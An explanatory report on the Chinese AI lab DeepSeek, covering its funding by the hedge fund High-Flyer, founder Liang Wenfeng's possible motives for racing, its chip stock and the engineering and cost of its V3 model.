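# DeepSeek and the question of why AI labs race: hedge-fund money, open releases and four explanations

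## What DeepSeek is and why its motives are disputed

DeepSeek is a Chinese company in Hangzhou that builds large language models, the software behind chatbots, and lets anyone download them for free. High-Flyer, a Chinese quantitative hedge fund (one that trades by computer model), set it up in 2023 and was its only backer until 2026. Liang Wenfeng founded both. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when its models V3 and R1 seemed to match much costlier American ones and investors sold technology shares heavily. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost $589 billion of market value in one day, according to the newsletter writer Linas.

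In 2026 DeepSeek took money from outsiders for the first time. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, reported for Bloomberg that a first round raised $7 billion and closed in June. A second round has since raised $15 billion, according to *Chinese AI startup DeekSeek raises $15 billion ahead of potential IPO*, an October Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Mint.

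DeepSeek's stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Liang has said since 2023 that he did not start the lab for profit. People who follow Chinese AI disagree about whether to believe him and, if not, what his motives are. The answer matters beyond DeepSeek because what would persuade an AI lab to slow down depends on why it is racing.

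### Liang Wenfeng and High-Flyer

Liang grew up in Zhanjiang, on China's southern coast, entered Zhejiang University at 17 and took a master's degree in information and communication engineering in 2010, according to Fortune (2025). He opened his first investment firm, Jacobi, in 2013, and High-Flyer followed. *The Madness of High-Flyer*, an interview by Lily Yu (于丽丽, 2023) for the Chinese business outlet Waves (also known as An Yong), gives High-Flyer's founding date as 2015; some accounts give 2016. Most founders of China's leading quantitative funds had worked at American or European hedge funds. Yu presented High-Flyer as the one exception, a local team that had taught itself finance.

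By 2021 the fund had grown to about 100 billion yuan, and Liang was buying thousands of Nvidia processors. Acquaintances thought this was a quirky hobby, according to a second Fortune article (2025) citing the Financial Times. Those chips gave the fund the means to start an AI lab.

He has stayed out of public view since. Feng (2026) noted in the South China Morning Post that only a couple of photographs of him circulate online. Fan and Li cite a Bloomberg estimate that puts his fortune at $36 billion, more than that of any other founder of an AI model company.

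### Models, weights, compute and APIs

A large language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers train it by having it predict the next fragment of text across an enormous amount of writing, adjusting the weights slightly after each error. To predict well, the model has to learn a great deal about what the writing describes, so once trained it can answer questions, translate and write computer code.

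A reasoning model is a large language model further trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. This written working, called a chain of thought, takes extra time and computing, and it helps most in fields such as mathematics and programming. R1 is DeepSeek's best-known reasoning model. An early version beat o1, the first reasoning model from the American company OpenAI, on several reasoning tests, according to *Deepseek*, the Chinese-technology newsletter ChinaTalk's annotated translation of a 2024 interview with Liang.

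An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained weights, so that anyone with suitable machines can run or adapt it. The term is narrower than "open source", the phrase that Liang and most reporters use, because the training data and code may stay private. DeepSeek announced R1 on 20 January 2025 and released its weights and code under the MIT License, which permits commercial use, according to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026). Liang told investors in May 2026 that the model DeepSeek gives away is the same one it runs for its own users, according to a leaked transcript that the Chinese financial site Gelonghui posted in Chinese.

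Compute means the chips and chip time available for training and running models. Nvidia's processors dominate the market, and American export rules restrict which ones Chinese firms may buy. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the chip bans and had never been money.

AI developers sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software use a model running on the developer's machines. They charge by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. DeepSeek's V2, released in May 2024, cut the cost of running a model to about one yuan per million tokens, a seventieth of the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, according to Waves. Open weights make it harder to sell access this way, since any rival with enough chips can download the model and sell access to it too.

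### From hedge fund to stock listing

Most of the dates in DeepSeek's history are firm, but a few are less certain. The date of V4 rests on Liang's remark in the May 2026 transcript that the last release came at about the end of April. Fan and Li say the first outside funding round closed in June, whereas The Low Down (2026), a newsletter from the consultancy Momentum Works, put it in May. The reports of listing plans rely on unnamed sources. In September, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the company had chosen a bank for a listing on Shanghai's technology-focused exchange, and in October the Journal's sources spoke of a listing early in 2027.

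| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 (2016 in some accounts) | Liang founds High-Flyer |
| May 2023 | High-Flyer names its new AI lab DeepSeek |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek releases V2 and sets off a price war in China |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3, a general-purpose model |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, a reasoning model |
| Late January 2025 | Technology shares fall worldwide |
| Late April 2026 | DeepSeek releases V4 |
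| 20 May 2026 | Liang answers investors' questions for nearly four hours |
| June 2026 | The first outside funding round closes |
| July 2026 | A transcript of the May meeting leaks; DeepSeek suspends talks on a second round |
| September 2026 | Reuters reports that DeepSeek has hired CITIC Securities for a listing |
| October 2026 | The second round raises $15 billion; DeepSeek aims to list in early 2027 |

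### The puzzle

One common explanation for why AI labs race is money. Frontier models cost more to build than most labs earn, so labs turn to investors. Investors want a return, and the largest returns seem likely to go to whoever is in front, so managers push ahead and treat caution as an expense. If that explanation is complete, a lab without outside investors should be in much less of a hurry.

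DeepSeek had no outside investors for its first three years. Liang told Yu in 2023 that basic research pays poorly and that if a commercial reason were required, "we probably can't" find one. The company's mission statement, as ChinaTalk quotes it, is about "unraveling the mystery of AGI with curiosity" and does not mention competition, safety or the stakes for humanity. Yet the lab pushed hard at the frontier. While most Chinese companies copied the design of Llama, Meta's open model, and moved on to building applications, DeepSeek's researchers spent months reworking the internal structure of their own model. The company then released V2, V3 and R1 within nine months.

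Liang has not always rejected outside funding or commerce. In 2023 he said that he was looking for other funders, and that venture capital firms were a poor fit because they wanted early products and a way to cash out. He also expected open releases to combine with some form of commerce. By mid-2024, Waves reported, DeepSeek was already profitable, and Liang said its API prices were slightly above cost. Chinese commentators now credit him with a principle of "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization", in a translation edited by Sinocism (2026), a newsletter on China. That is stricter than what he told Waves in 2024, when he ruled out raising money only "in the short term".

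Even with these qualifications, pressure from outside shareholders did not cause V2, V3 or R1, because DeepSeek had no shareholders outside High-Flyer at the time, though they may make demands from now on. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an August 2026 essay on the leaked transcript, noted that Liang's motives have puzzled China watchers from the beginning.

### Four explanations

The commercial explanation is that DeepSeek seeks profit as other firms do, but over a longer horizon. On this view, its free models, low prices and lack of interest in early revenue are investments in a position that will be profitable once the AI market is far larger.

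According to the prestige explanation, the people at DeepSeek want to satisfy their curiosity, get credit for discoveries and earn their peers' respect. They value money as a way to buy chips, and they publish openly to get that credit.

The national explanation is that China's standing and the interests of the Chinese state drive DeepSeek's conduct. The motive might be Liang's own wish to see China originate technology instead of copying it, or it might come from outside the company, through official favour and pressure.

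In a coordination trap, each party races because the others might, though all would prefer that none did. If DeepSeek is in one, it would keep racing regardless of what it hoped to win, because a lab that stops while others advance risks losing its staff, its relevance and its influence over what comes next.

Three of the explanations, profit, prestige and national standing, name prizes a lab might race for. The fourth, a coordination trap, is a structure of incentives that needs some prize to operate on, so it can hold together with any of the others. A lab that cares only about discovery still has a reason to hurry if the credit goes to whoever publishes first. A founder may also want to be rich, admired and useful to his country, and a single decision, such as releasing a model for free, may serve all three aims. This makes the explanations hard to separate by looking at any one release.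 They are easier to tell apart when the prizes conflict, for instance when openness reduces revenue or when the state would prefer secrecy.

DeepSeek's speed alone does not show whether it is racing. Racing means trying to advance capabilities faster than one otherwise would because of where rivals are or may soon be. Researchers absorbed in a hard problem may work very fast without paying attention to anyone else's timetable.

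### What Liang has said, and how far to trust it

Much of the argument over motive depends on Liang's own words, of which there are few records. He had given only two interviews up to January 2025, both to Waves, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a reprint of a Reuters profile. The May 2026 transcript is the third substantial record.

Waves published the first interview on 23 May 2023, the month High-Flyer named the lab. Liang spoke on the record, when DeepSeek had no product to promote and no outside shareholders to please. But he was recruiting researchers, and said that hiring had begun at the end of 2022 and the team still needed people. A founder competing for young scientists against far larger companies has a reason to talk about curiosity. Yu's article also openly admires its subject. Most people cite an English version by a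 volunteer translator, who flagged at least one quotation as impossible to confirm.

The second interview appeared on 17 July 2024, after V2 had started the price war. It covers openness and China's place in research more fully than the first, and readers can compare at least two English translations. The differences in wording seem mostly harmless. For example, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, had praised DeepSeek's staff in English, and his phrase, translated into Chinese and back, appears in ChinaTalk's version as both "unfathomable geniuses" and "inscrutable wizards". Waves again wrote as an admirer, calling Liang an idealist who puts right and wrong before profit and loss, but the interview is worth taking seriously because Liang made checkable statements about his own future conduct. He said DeepSeek would not switch to closed models, and the company was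 still releasing open ones two years later. His statement about fundraising covered only the short term, and it held for nearly two years.

The May 2026 transcript is the most detailed of the three and the least well verified. It records an online meeting on 20 May between Liang and investors in the first funding round, and it spread on Chinese social media in late July. National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper, obtained a copy of roughly 34,000 characters from a session of three hours and 44 minutes. According to EconoTimes, the newspaper reported that an institution involved in the investment confirmed the meeting and considered the contents credible. DeepSeek has not confirmed the text, according to Feng, and Bloomberg has not verified it.

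Some indirect evidence supports the transcript. Fan and Li's sources attributed the July suspension of the second round partly to Liang's frustration at online reports of what he had told investors. That fits a genuine leak better than a forgery, though a founder might resent a distorted text just as much. Bloomberg separately reported that Liang promised investors in at least one meeting to keep his models open while pursuing AGI, and both commitments recur in the transcript. It is fair to conclude that the meeting took place and that the transcript conveys its gist, but individual figures and phrases deserve much less confidence.

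In Gelonghui's version, the host asks the investors not to record the screen or pass on sensitive details, such as the number of chips. Liang therefore had some reason to think he was speaking privately, and he may have been franker than in a press interview. But he was also taking these investors' money, which gave him good reason to seem both principled and financially secure. ChinaTalk noticed that the dangers of AGI never came up in four hours. Investors chose most of the topics, so this is only weak evidence of what Liang thinks in private.

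No official text exists in any language, and the versions in circulation differ:

- Gelonghui's Chinese text claims to be complete. It is still visibly the product of speech-recognition software, with broken sentences and misheard names.
- The Low Down translated selected questions and answers, with a warning about possible errors and omissions.
- Sinocism edited a machine translation of a Chinese account that had itself undergone light editing.
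- Another English version warns that software transcribed and arranged it, that it does not identify speakers, and that names and numbers may be wrong.

Some of the slips change the meaning. In The Low Down, an investor asks about catching up with the level of "MILES", which the newsletter's note explains as DeepSeek's own training software. The Chinese instead has "Office" and "MIS" as two levels to reach. The speakers far more likely meant Opus and Mythos, two of Anthropic's models, because a later question is about matching "O4.7". ChinaTalk's paraphrase also changes a remark that bears on the national explanation. In the Chinese, Liang says DeepSeek must support itself because the government will not give him a cent, but the paraphrase turns this into a statement about what would happen if the company failed.

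The worst errors are in an English translation carried by 36Kr, the Chinese media company that owns Waves. It inflates sums in yuan tenfold, an easy mistake because Chinese counts large amounts in units of a hundred million. In Sinocism's parallel Chinese and English text, the first funding round is about 50 billion yuan, which a tenfold error would turn into 500 billion. The 36Kr translation also garbles Liang's line on open source, which is the line most often quoted as evidence of his motives. In Gelonghui's Chinese text, he describes open releases as a form of restraint, like low prices, and says DeepSeek will continue them, probably including its strongest models.

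## How a hedge fund paid for an AI lab, 2015 to 2025

High-Flyer's earnings paid for DeepSeek's first three years. The freedom this gave Liang depended on how large and steady the earnings were, and on who else had a claim to them.

### How High-Flyer earned its money

Liang and two university classmates began trading Chinese shares in 2008, according to *Liang Wenfeng built DeepSeek in the shadow of a hedge fund rout*, a Bloomberg article that TechCentral republished in January 2025. They tried picking shares by judgment, then arbitrage (profiting from price gaps between related assets). In 2015, the year they founded High-Flyer, they settled on letting a computer model choose the trades, at first using only prices and trading volumes. In 2016 they tried machine learning, in which software infers patterns from examples instead of following hand-written rules, and built it into the firm's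 products in 2018. High-Flyer claimed in a 2020 brochure that its flagship fund had beaten the CSI 500, an index of smaller Chinese companies, by a combined 120 percentage points over three years. Fortune, citing the New York Times, reported that High-Flyer profited from the impulsive small investors who dominate China's market.

Most of the money in a hedge fund belongs to clients, and the firm that runs it earns its income from fees. It usually charges a management fee, which is a small percentage of the assets each year regardless of results, and a performance fee, which is a share of any gains. High-Flyer sold its funds directly to clients. Liang told Yu that this meant more profit from the same assets because no middleman took a cut.

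Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder Liang's funds surge 57% as China quants boom* (2026) reported that High-Flyer's funds returned an average of 56.6% in 2025 and that the firm managed more than 70 billion yuan. Li Minghong, an investment director at the Shanghai firm E Tiger, estimated that High-Flyer could have taken in more than $700 million, assuming a 1% management fee and a 20% share of gains.

Li's figure can be reconstructed by assuming that 70 billion yuan was the year-end total and that clients neither added nor withdrew money. The funds then began the year with 44.7 billion yuan (70 divided by 1.566) and gained 25.3 billion. A fifth of the gain is 5.1 billion yuan, and 1% of the average balance adds about 0.6 billion. The total of 5.6 billion yuan is roughly $780 million at 7.25 yuan to the dollar.

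The result depends heavily on the contract terms. High-Flyer's funds aim to beat a share index, and its contracts may give it a fifth of the gain above that index rather than of the whole gain. The table shows what the firm would earn on those terms in a year when the index rose 30%, and what it would earn in a year with no gains.

| Illustrative case | Management fee | Share of gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
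| 2025, with 20% of the whole gain | 0.6bn yuan | 5.1bn yuan | 5.6bn yuan ($780m) |
| 2025, with 20% of the gain above an index that rose 30% | 0.6bn yuan | 2.4bn yuan | 3.0bn yuan ($410m) |
| A year without gains, on 60bn yuan of assets | 0.6bn yuan | none | 0.6bn yuan ($83m) |

The inputs are also uncertain. Bloomberg put the firm's assets at around 60 billion yuan in January 2025, well above the 44.7 billion in the worked example, so either clients withdrew a lot of money during the year or one of the totals is imprecise. China Economic Review's *DeepSeek founder's High-Flyer ranks among China's top hedge-fund firms* (2026) repeats the 56.6% return, but both outlets took it from the consultancy PaiPaiWang, which ranks only products whose managers share data. High-Flyer must also pay its staff, its taxes and its other owners out of its fees before any money reaches an AI lab.

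Even with those doubts, the table shows that a quantitative fund's income can vary almost tenfold between a good year and a flat one, while a lab has bills to pay every year.

### From one card to 10,000

Liang told Yu that High-Flyer's stock of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips used to train AI models) grew gradually, from a single card to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and then 10,000. At first the firm kept them in a commercial data centre. Once it had more than a few hundred cards, the data centre could no longer meet its needs, and High-Flyer built its own server room.

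High-Flyer went on to build two large clusters, groups of machines wired together to work as one. Baptista (2025), in *High-Flyer, the AI quant fund behind China's DeepSeek*, a Reuters article, reconstructed their history from the firm's website and social media posts. Fire-Flyer 1 had 1,100 chips, cost 200 million yuan and began running in 2020. High-Flyer finished Fire-Flyer 2 a year later, with about 10,000 chips, for 1 billion yuan ($138 million). Baptista describes both clusters as made up entirely of Nvidia's A100 chips. That fits poorly with Liang's account, because the 1,000 cards he dated to 2019 must have been an older type. Nvidia did not announce the A100 until May 2020.

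High-Flyer had completed its purchase about a year before Washington banned exports of the A100 to China in September 2022, so this part of its stock raises no question of smuggling. Yu cites a Caijing report that no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 GPUs by 2023.

*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), which Liang co-wrote, explains how High-Flyer built the second cluster cheaply. Nvidia's standard server for this work, the DGX-A100, joins eight chips by very fast direct links and has nine network cards. High-Flyer instead bought the plainer version of the A100 that fits an ordinary expansion slot, and put eight in each machine with a single network card. By the team's measurements, each chip ran at about 83% of the speed of its DGX counterpart, and each machine cost 60% as much. The simpler network needed only 122 switches to connect roughly 1,250 machines, against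 1,320 for a DGX cluster of that size. In the paper's relative prices, the whole system cost 11,600 units, compared with 23,000 for the DGX cluster.

The saving created a bottleneck that the team had to solve in software. When thousands of chips train one model together, each processes a different portion of the data and calculates its own corrections to the weights. The chips must add up these corrections before the next step, and the exchange is slow when there are few fast links between them. High-Flyer's program, HFReduce, copies the corrections to each machine's ordinary processor, which adds them and trades totals with other machines while the GPUs keep calculating. An and colleagues found that with HFReduce, an older image-recognition model trained in half the time it took with standard software. An early DeepSeek language model ran 7.4 times faster on 320 chips than on 40, close to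 the ideal of eight.

No outsider has checked these figures, and the prices are the team's own. If the ratio is right, a standard design would have cost about 2 billion yuan. The difference is about what High-Flyer would have earned in a year from a 1% fee on the roughly 90 billion yuan it managed at its 2021 peak.

### Why Liang bought the chips

Liang told Yu that High-Flyer had bought the chips mainly out of curiosity about what AI could do. Many people assumed they were for predicting share prices, but Liang said that if the firm did nothing but quantitative investing, "just a few cards would be enough". He compared the cluster to a piano that a family buys because it can afford one and has people eager to play. When Yu suggested that GPUs lose a fifth of their value each year, Liang answered that the firm had sold old cards second-hand without losing much.

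There is some outside support for Liang's account. *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025) cites a business partner who told the Financial Times that Liang talked at their first meeting about building a 10,000-chip cluster to train his own models. Liang could explain his purpose only by saying it would change the game, and the partner did not take him seriously. Liang presumably had no business plan for the chips, or he would have mentioned it.

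An and colleagues' paper casts some doubt on the story that Liang foresaw the boom in language models. They chose the cheaper version of the A100 chip because most models of the time, such as those for recognising images, had under a billion parameters and needed little memory. They left room for faster links between pairs of chips and added them once large language models became their main work. So High-Flyer built a general research machine in 2021, with some allowance for bigger models. Curiosity could explain that, but so could a fund's wish to try new methods on markets. Liang said the firm was researching whether one concise model could describe an entire financial market.

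Yu raised the more cynical possibility that the AI work was publicity for the fund. Liang replied that High-Flyer no longer raised much money from the public. The firm had closed its funds to new money in November 2021. That makes publicity a less likely motive for the later spending than for the cluster, which the firm planned while it was still growing fast.

### How many chips DeepSeek had by 2025

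The 10,000 A100s are the best-documented number, since the people who ran the machines published a technical description of them. But they are not the whole stock. Baptista reports that DeepSeek has acknowledged training V2 and V3 on two other Nvidia chips, the H800 and the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American rules. The H800 calculates as fast as the top-end H100 but exchanges data more slowly, and the H20 is a much weaker chip.

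Outside estimates are several times higher. In *DeepSeek Debates*, written for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put the total at around 50,000 Hopper chips, the generation that includes all three models. They counted about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, so the remaining 30,000 or so are presumably H20s. They also reported that DeepSeek had many more H20s on order and shared its chips with High-Flyer, which used them for trading as well as research. They valued the servers at about $1.6 billion and put their operating cost at $944 million.

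This estimate rests on SemiAnalysis's proprietary model of the chip market, without named sellers or shipping records, but it seems better than the claim that circulated alongside it. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the American data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s and could not admit it because of export controls. Baptista noted that Wang offered no evidence. Bloomberg had also named Dylan Patel, the SemiAnalysis report's first author, among analysts speculating that DeepSeek needed at least 50,000 H100s. A few days later Patel and colleagues wrote that the 50,000 Hoppers in their estimate were not the same as 50,000 H100s. The same round number appears in all three places, but this is weak confirmation because the people citing it may have been repeating each other.

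The estimates can be checked against what High-Flyer could afford. On the disclosed figures alone, the two clusters cost 1.2 billion yuan, or about $41 million a year if the firm spread the price over four years. Liang put power and maintenance at about 1% of hardware cost a year, which is plausible for a cluster that An and colleagues say draws just over 3 megawatts. Patel and colleagues reckoned that DeepSeek had about 150 staff, who would cost $45 million a year at an assumed $300,000 each. Together these costs come to just under $90 million a year, close to what High-Flyer would earn in a year when its funds made no gains.

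By SemiAnalysis's figures, hardware and operation cost roughly $640 million a year over the same four years, before salaries. High-Flyer would bring in that much only in an exceptional year such as 2025, and the chips supposedly arrived earlier, while the fund was struggling. Either the estimate is too high, perhaps because it includes orders DeepSeek had not yet paid for, or Liang had large reserves from earlier profits. Large reserves are a real possibility, since Liang told Yu that High-Flyer gave hundreds of millions of yuan to charity every year and could redirect that money to research if necessary. DeepSeek's actual budget remains private, and Baptista could not establish how much the fund had put in. The widely repeated figure of under $6 million covers only the chip time for V3's main training run.

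### The 2023 founding and who owned the lab

DeepSeek grew out of a deep-learning research branch of High-Flyer also called Fire-Flyer, according to WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*. In April 2023, High-Flyer announced its plan to pursue AGI. It named the lab a month later and lent it staff at first. Liang said the lab's existing chips and engineers gave it half of what it needed to enter the field.

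Caixin Global's *How China's Quant Funds Became AI Incubators* (2025) reported that other quantitative funds, including Ubiquant, were also investing heavily in language models and filling a gap that venture capital had left. These firms already had money, chips and engineers who understood machine learning, so DeepSeek's origin looks less unusual than it did in 2023.

By early 2025 Liang owned about 84% of DeepSeek and people connected with High-Flyer held the rest, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *Why DeepSeek's CEO is turning down millions in funding* (Gülen, 2025). Most of his stake was indirect. Caproasia (2026) reported that until April 2026 he held only 1% in his own name and a partnership called Cheng'en was the other shareholder.

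Chinese corporate records, as Baptista read them, gave Liang 55% of High-Flyer's management company and 99% of its votes, with other executives holding the remaining shares. He owned a much larger share of DeepSeek, which High-Flyer's research budget was supporting. His co-owners at High-Flyer gave up some of their profits to fund DeepSeek and did not have the votes to stop him. The fund's clients had no stake in DeepSeek.

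### Turning investors away

Liang's reluctance to take outside money began with a poor fit between him and investors. He told Yu that he found venture capital firms too impatient. Patel and colleagues say that outside investors had little interest in 2023 because DeepSeek had no business model, and Gülen reports that Liang approached several firms, some of them foreign, without success. Gülen also quotes him as saying in 2023 that he did not want to share control of his company. Those words do not appear in the English text of the interview he gave Yu that year, so they are probably a paraphrase wrongly presented as a quotation.

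Investors approached Liang after R1's release. Mint's *Investors Want a Piece of DeepSeek. Its Founder Says Not Now* (2025), a reprint of the Journal's March article, reported that he turned down proposals to make quick money and told would-be investors he wanted to keep the ethos of a science project. It also reported that he feared outsiders would interfere in decisions. The Standard's *DeepSeek founder in no rush to make money* adds that he was wary of investors linked to the government because ties to Beijing could make DeepSeek's models harder to spread abroad.

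The claim that Tencent and Alibaba, two of China's largest technology companies, made offers is less certain. Nover, in *DeepSeek says no to outside investment — for now*, lists them among the companies that tried to invest. Quartz's *DeepSeek's founder isn't interested in investors for now* describes only interest in possible collaboration. Both summarise the same Journal article, which relied on unnamed sources, and none of the three gives the size of any offer. The reports that DeepSeek was refusing outside investment are well supported, since it took none for another year.

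Control was probably not his only reason for waiting to raise money. If the chip bans still limited him more than money did, as they had in 2024, new funds would have bought little that he could legally use. If he expected the company's valuation to rise, he also had a commercial reason to wait.

### Whether the money came without pressure

The fund behind DeepSeek was in trouble for much of this period. The lab's early funding is often described as patient money, which is true in the sense that it had no outside shareholders.

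High-Flyer ran into trouble in late 2021, just after it had finished its second cluster. Bloomberg's *China's Top Quant Hedge Fund High-Flyer Apologizes for Losses*, published that December, reported that one of its main funds had fallen 13% in three months while the index it tracked fell 1%. High-Flyer told clients it felt "deeply guilty". It blamed its AI for mistiming trades and said the models tended to take on more risk when markets swung sharply, which deepened the losses. The firm had already stopped accepting new money and dropped its withdrawal fee. In March 2022 its head of marketing advised clients who disliked volatility to take their money out.

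A second shock came in February 2024, when shares in small companies plunged. New Straits Times' *Hedge Funds Struggle to Calm Investors* (2024) reported that High-Flyer was among the firms writing to clients to explain poor results and promise tighter risk management, and that regulators were increasing their scrutiny of large traders. China tightened its rules on quantitative funds that year. High-Flyer also abandoned its market-neutral funds, which bet on some shares rising and others falling, and kept only those that profit when shares rise. By January 2025 its assets were more than a third below their peak.

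Fortune links DeepSeek's founding to this history, describing High-Flyer as turning to AI to align with a national priority while regulators put pressure on its main business. The dates only partly support this account. High-Flyer built its clusters in the boom years, before the losses, so regulatory pressure cannot explain why it bought the chips. The pressure could have influenced the 2023 decision to put the firm's resources into a separate lab, because by then High-Flyer was a shrinking trading business in a sector that officials distrusted, and AI offered a better prospect. Liang has not given this as a reason, though he would have had little to gain by doing so.

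High-Flyer was also under some pressure from its clients. They had no say over how it spent its fees, but they could leave, and weak returns meant a smaller management fee and little or no share of gains. They also had reason to wonder whether Liang's attention was elsewhere. Other people run the funds day to day (Bloomberg names the chief executive, Simon Lu, and a co-founder, Xu Jin), and the strong returns of 2025 suggest that the lab did no lasting harm. No one can know whether the funds would have done better in 2022 to 2024 with Liang's full attention.

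None of this seems to have affected DeepSeek's behaviour as impatient shareholders might have. Liang's remark that money was never the problem came five months after the 2024 rout. He turned investors away in March 2025, after three poor years and before the fund's recovery, when a lab short of cash would have been most tempted to accept. The funding did make DeepSeek dependent on one volatile business, which was tolerable for a lab spending $90 million a year but much less so for one spending $600 million. Liang took outside money in 2026, even though the fund had just had an excellent year.

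### The rumour that High-Flyer bet against Nvidia

DeepSeek's model set off the January 2025 sell-off, and because a hedge fund owner controlled the lab, some people suspected that he had profited from it. *Is Deepseek more an attack on Wall Street than an AI innovation?*, an opinion piece by Minevich for City AM, repeated social media claims that High-Flyer had used $600 million to $800 million to short American shares (borrow and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price) and might have made $6 billion to $8 billion in a day. Minevich added "if true" and offered no evidence.

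Nvidia fell about 17%, so an ordinary short sale of $800 million of its shares would have earned about $136 million. A tenfold return would have required options, contracts that can multiply in value when a price moves suddenly. Nvidia's shares did not fall sharply until 27 January, a week after R1's release, so anyone planning to trade on R1 would have had to guess that investors would ignore it for that long and then panic. In a MarketWatch story reposted under the title *I was wondering how the big Nvidia short happened*, the blogger Jeffrey Emanuel recalled explaining to a hedge-fund friend, days after the release and before the market had reacted, why he thought Nvidia was overvalued.

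High-Flyer's results do not show such a windfall either. A $6 billion gain would have been about 43 billion yuan, roughly 70% of everything the firm managed at the time. Its 2025 returns were high but in line with a very good year for funds that hold Chinese shares, and a rival without a comparably famous AI lab did better. Those figures cover only client funds, so they cannot rule out a private bet by Liang or his partners. But Liang would have had less need to raise money for DeepSeek the following year if he had just made several billion dollars.

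High-Flyer's Chinese holdings create a better-documented conflict of interest. Channelchek's *DeepSeek's Founder Is Playing a Different Game With His Hedge Fund* reported that in 2026 two High-Flyer companies bought shares in the memory-chip maker CXMT and the robot maker Unitree before they went public, and that almost half of the funds' allocations that year went to semiconductors and their suppliers. Liang controls a fund that owns shares in some Chinese chip companies, and his lab's choice of hardware could raise or lower their value. No published evidence suggests that he has used either the lab or the fund to benefit the other.

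## V3, R1 and V4: how they were built, what they cost, what was released

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, less than High-Flyer would earn in a month from a 1% management fee. The figure is believable for the single training run it covers. DeepSeek kept the run cheap with several engineering methods, some to work around the slow connections between the H800 chips that American export rules then allowed it to buy.

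### Multi-head latent attention

A language model writes one token at a time, using a mechanism called attention to draw on the earlier tokens. Each earlier token has a key, a list of numbers that marks what it may be relevant to, and a value, a list that carries its content. The model compares the new token's query, also a list of numbers, with every key and blends the values according to how well their keys match. Each layer of the network makes many such comparisons in parallel, each known as a head.

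The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the chip stores them in the KV cache. When texts are long, this cache fills the chip's fastest memory and limits how many people one machine can serve.

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA) in V2 to shrink the cache, and kept it in V3. In the conventional design, the chip stores a key and a value for every head, for each token in each layer. V3 has 128 heads, and each key or value is 128 numbers long, so this would take 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers. With MLA, the chip stores one compressed vector of 512 numbers, from which it rebuilds the keys and values of every head, plus a key of 64 numbers that records the token's position. That makes 576 numbers, about one fifty-seventh as many.

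That comparison overstates the practical advantage, because other developers had already shrunk their caches by letting groups of heads share keys and values. MLA gave better results than sharing in DeepSeek's own experiments for V2, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, was unsure in *What went into training DeepSeek R1* how far to trust them. MLA also does little to reduce arithmetic. Epoch AI calculated that in the model behind R1, attention takes as much arithmetic as the weights once a text reaches about 5,000 tokens, compared with around 50,000 in Meta's Llama 3 70B.

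### Mixture-of-experts

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, about 5.5%, on any one token. It uses a mixture-of-experts design, which splits part of each layer into many small networks called experts. A router scores how well each expert suits the current token, sends the token to the eight that score highest, and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. Every token also passes through a shared part that handles general work. V3 therefore does about as much arithmetic per token as a much smaller model, but the machines running it must still hold all 671 billion parameters in memory.

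The design works badly if the router keeps choosing the same few experts, because some chips are then overloaded while others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. V3 instead gives each expert a small adjustable bonus that affects only which experts the router picks. After every training step, the software lowers the bonus for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

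Communication was a bigger problem. The experts sit on different machines, so tokens must move between them, and DeepSeek found that V3 would spend about as long moving data as calculating. Links inside one of its machines carried 160 gigabytes a second, while links between machines carried 50. The engineers limited each token to experts on at most four machines, and sent data over the slow links once before distributing it over the fast ones. They also wrote a schedule called DualPipe, which sends the data for one batch of text while the chips calculate on another, so each step takes roughly half as long as it would if the two jobs ran one after the other.

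### Training in 8-bit numbers

Most developers at the time trained large models with 16-bit numbers. V3 did most of its multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed and halves the memory those numbers need. But 8 bits cover a narrow range, so one unusually large value can make the small values that share its scale lose precision. To limit this, DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale.

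The H800 added a further error because its fast circuits stored running totals with only about 14 bits of precision. This caused errors of nearly 2% in one test multiplication. DeepSeek's software fixed the problem by moving the partial totals to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 additions. In trials on two smaller models, training error stayed within 0.25% of that of the 16-bit version.

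### What the $5.6 million covers

The report divides V3's chip time into three stages and prices every hour at $2, an assumed rental rate for an H800.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328m |
| Extending the length of text V3 can handle | 119,000 | $0.238m |
| Post-training (teaching it to follow instructions) | 5,000 | $0.010m |
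| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576m |

Pre-training took 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens. The full run works out to about 1,300 hours, or 54 days, on a cluster of 2,048 H800s.

A rough calculation suggests that these numbers are plausible. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. For V3 that means 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Spread over 2.664 million chip-hours, that is about 340 trillion operations a second for each H800, around a sixth of the chip's theoretical maximum with 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek could therefore have trained V3 within the claimed budget without extraordinary efficiency or a hidden stock of better chips.

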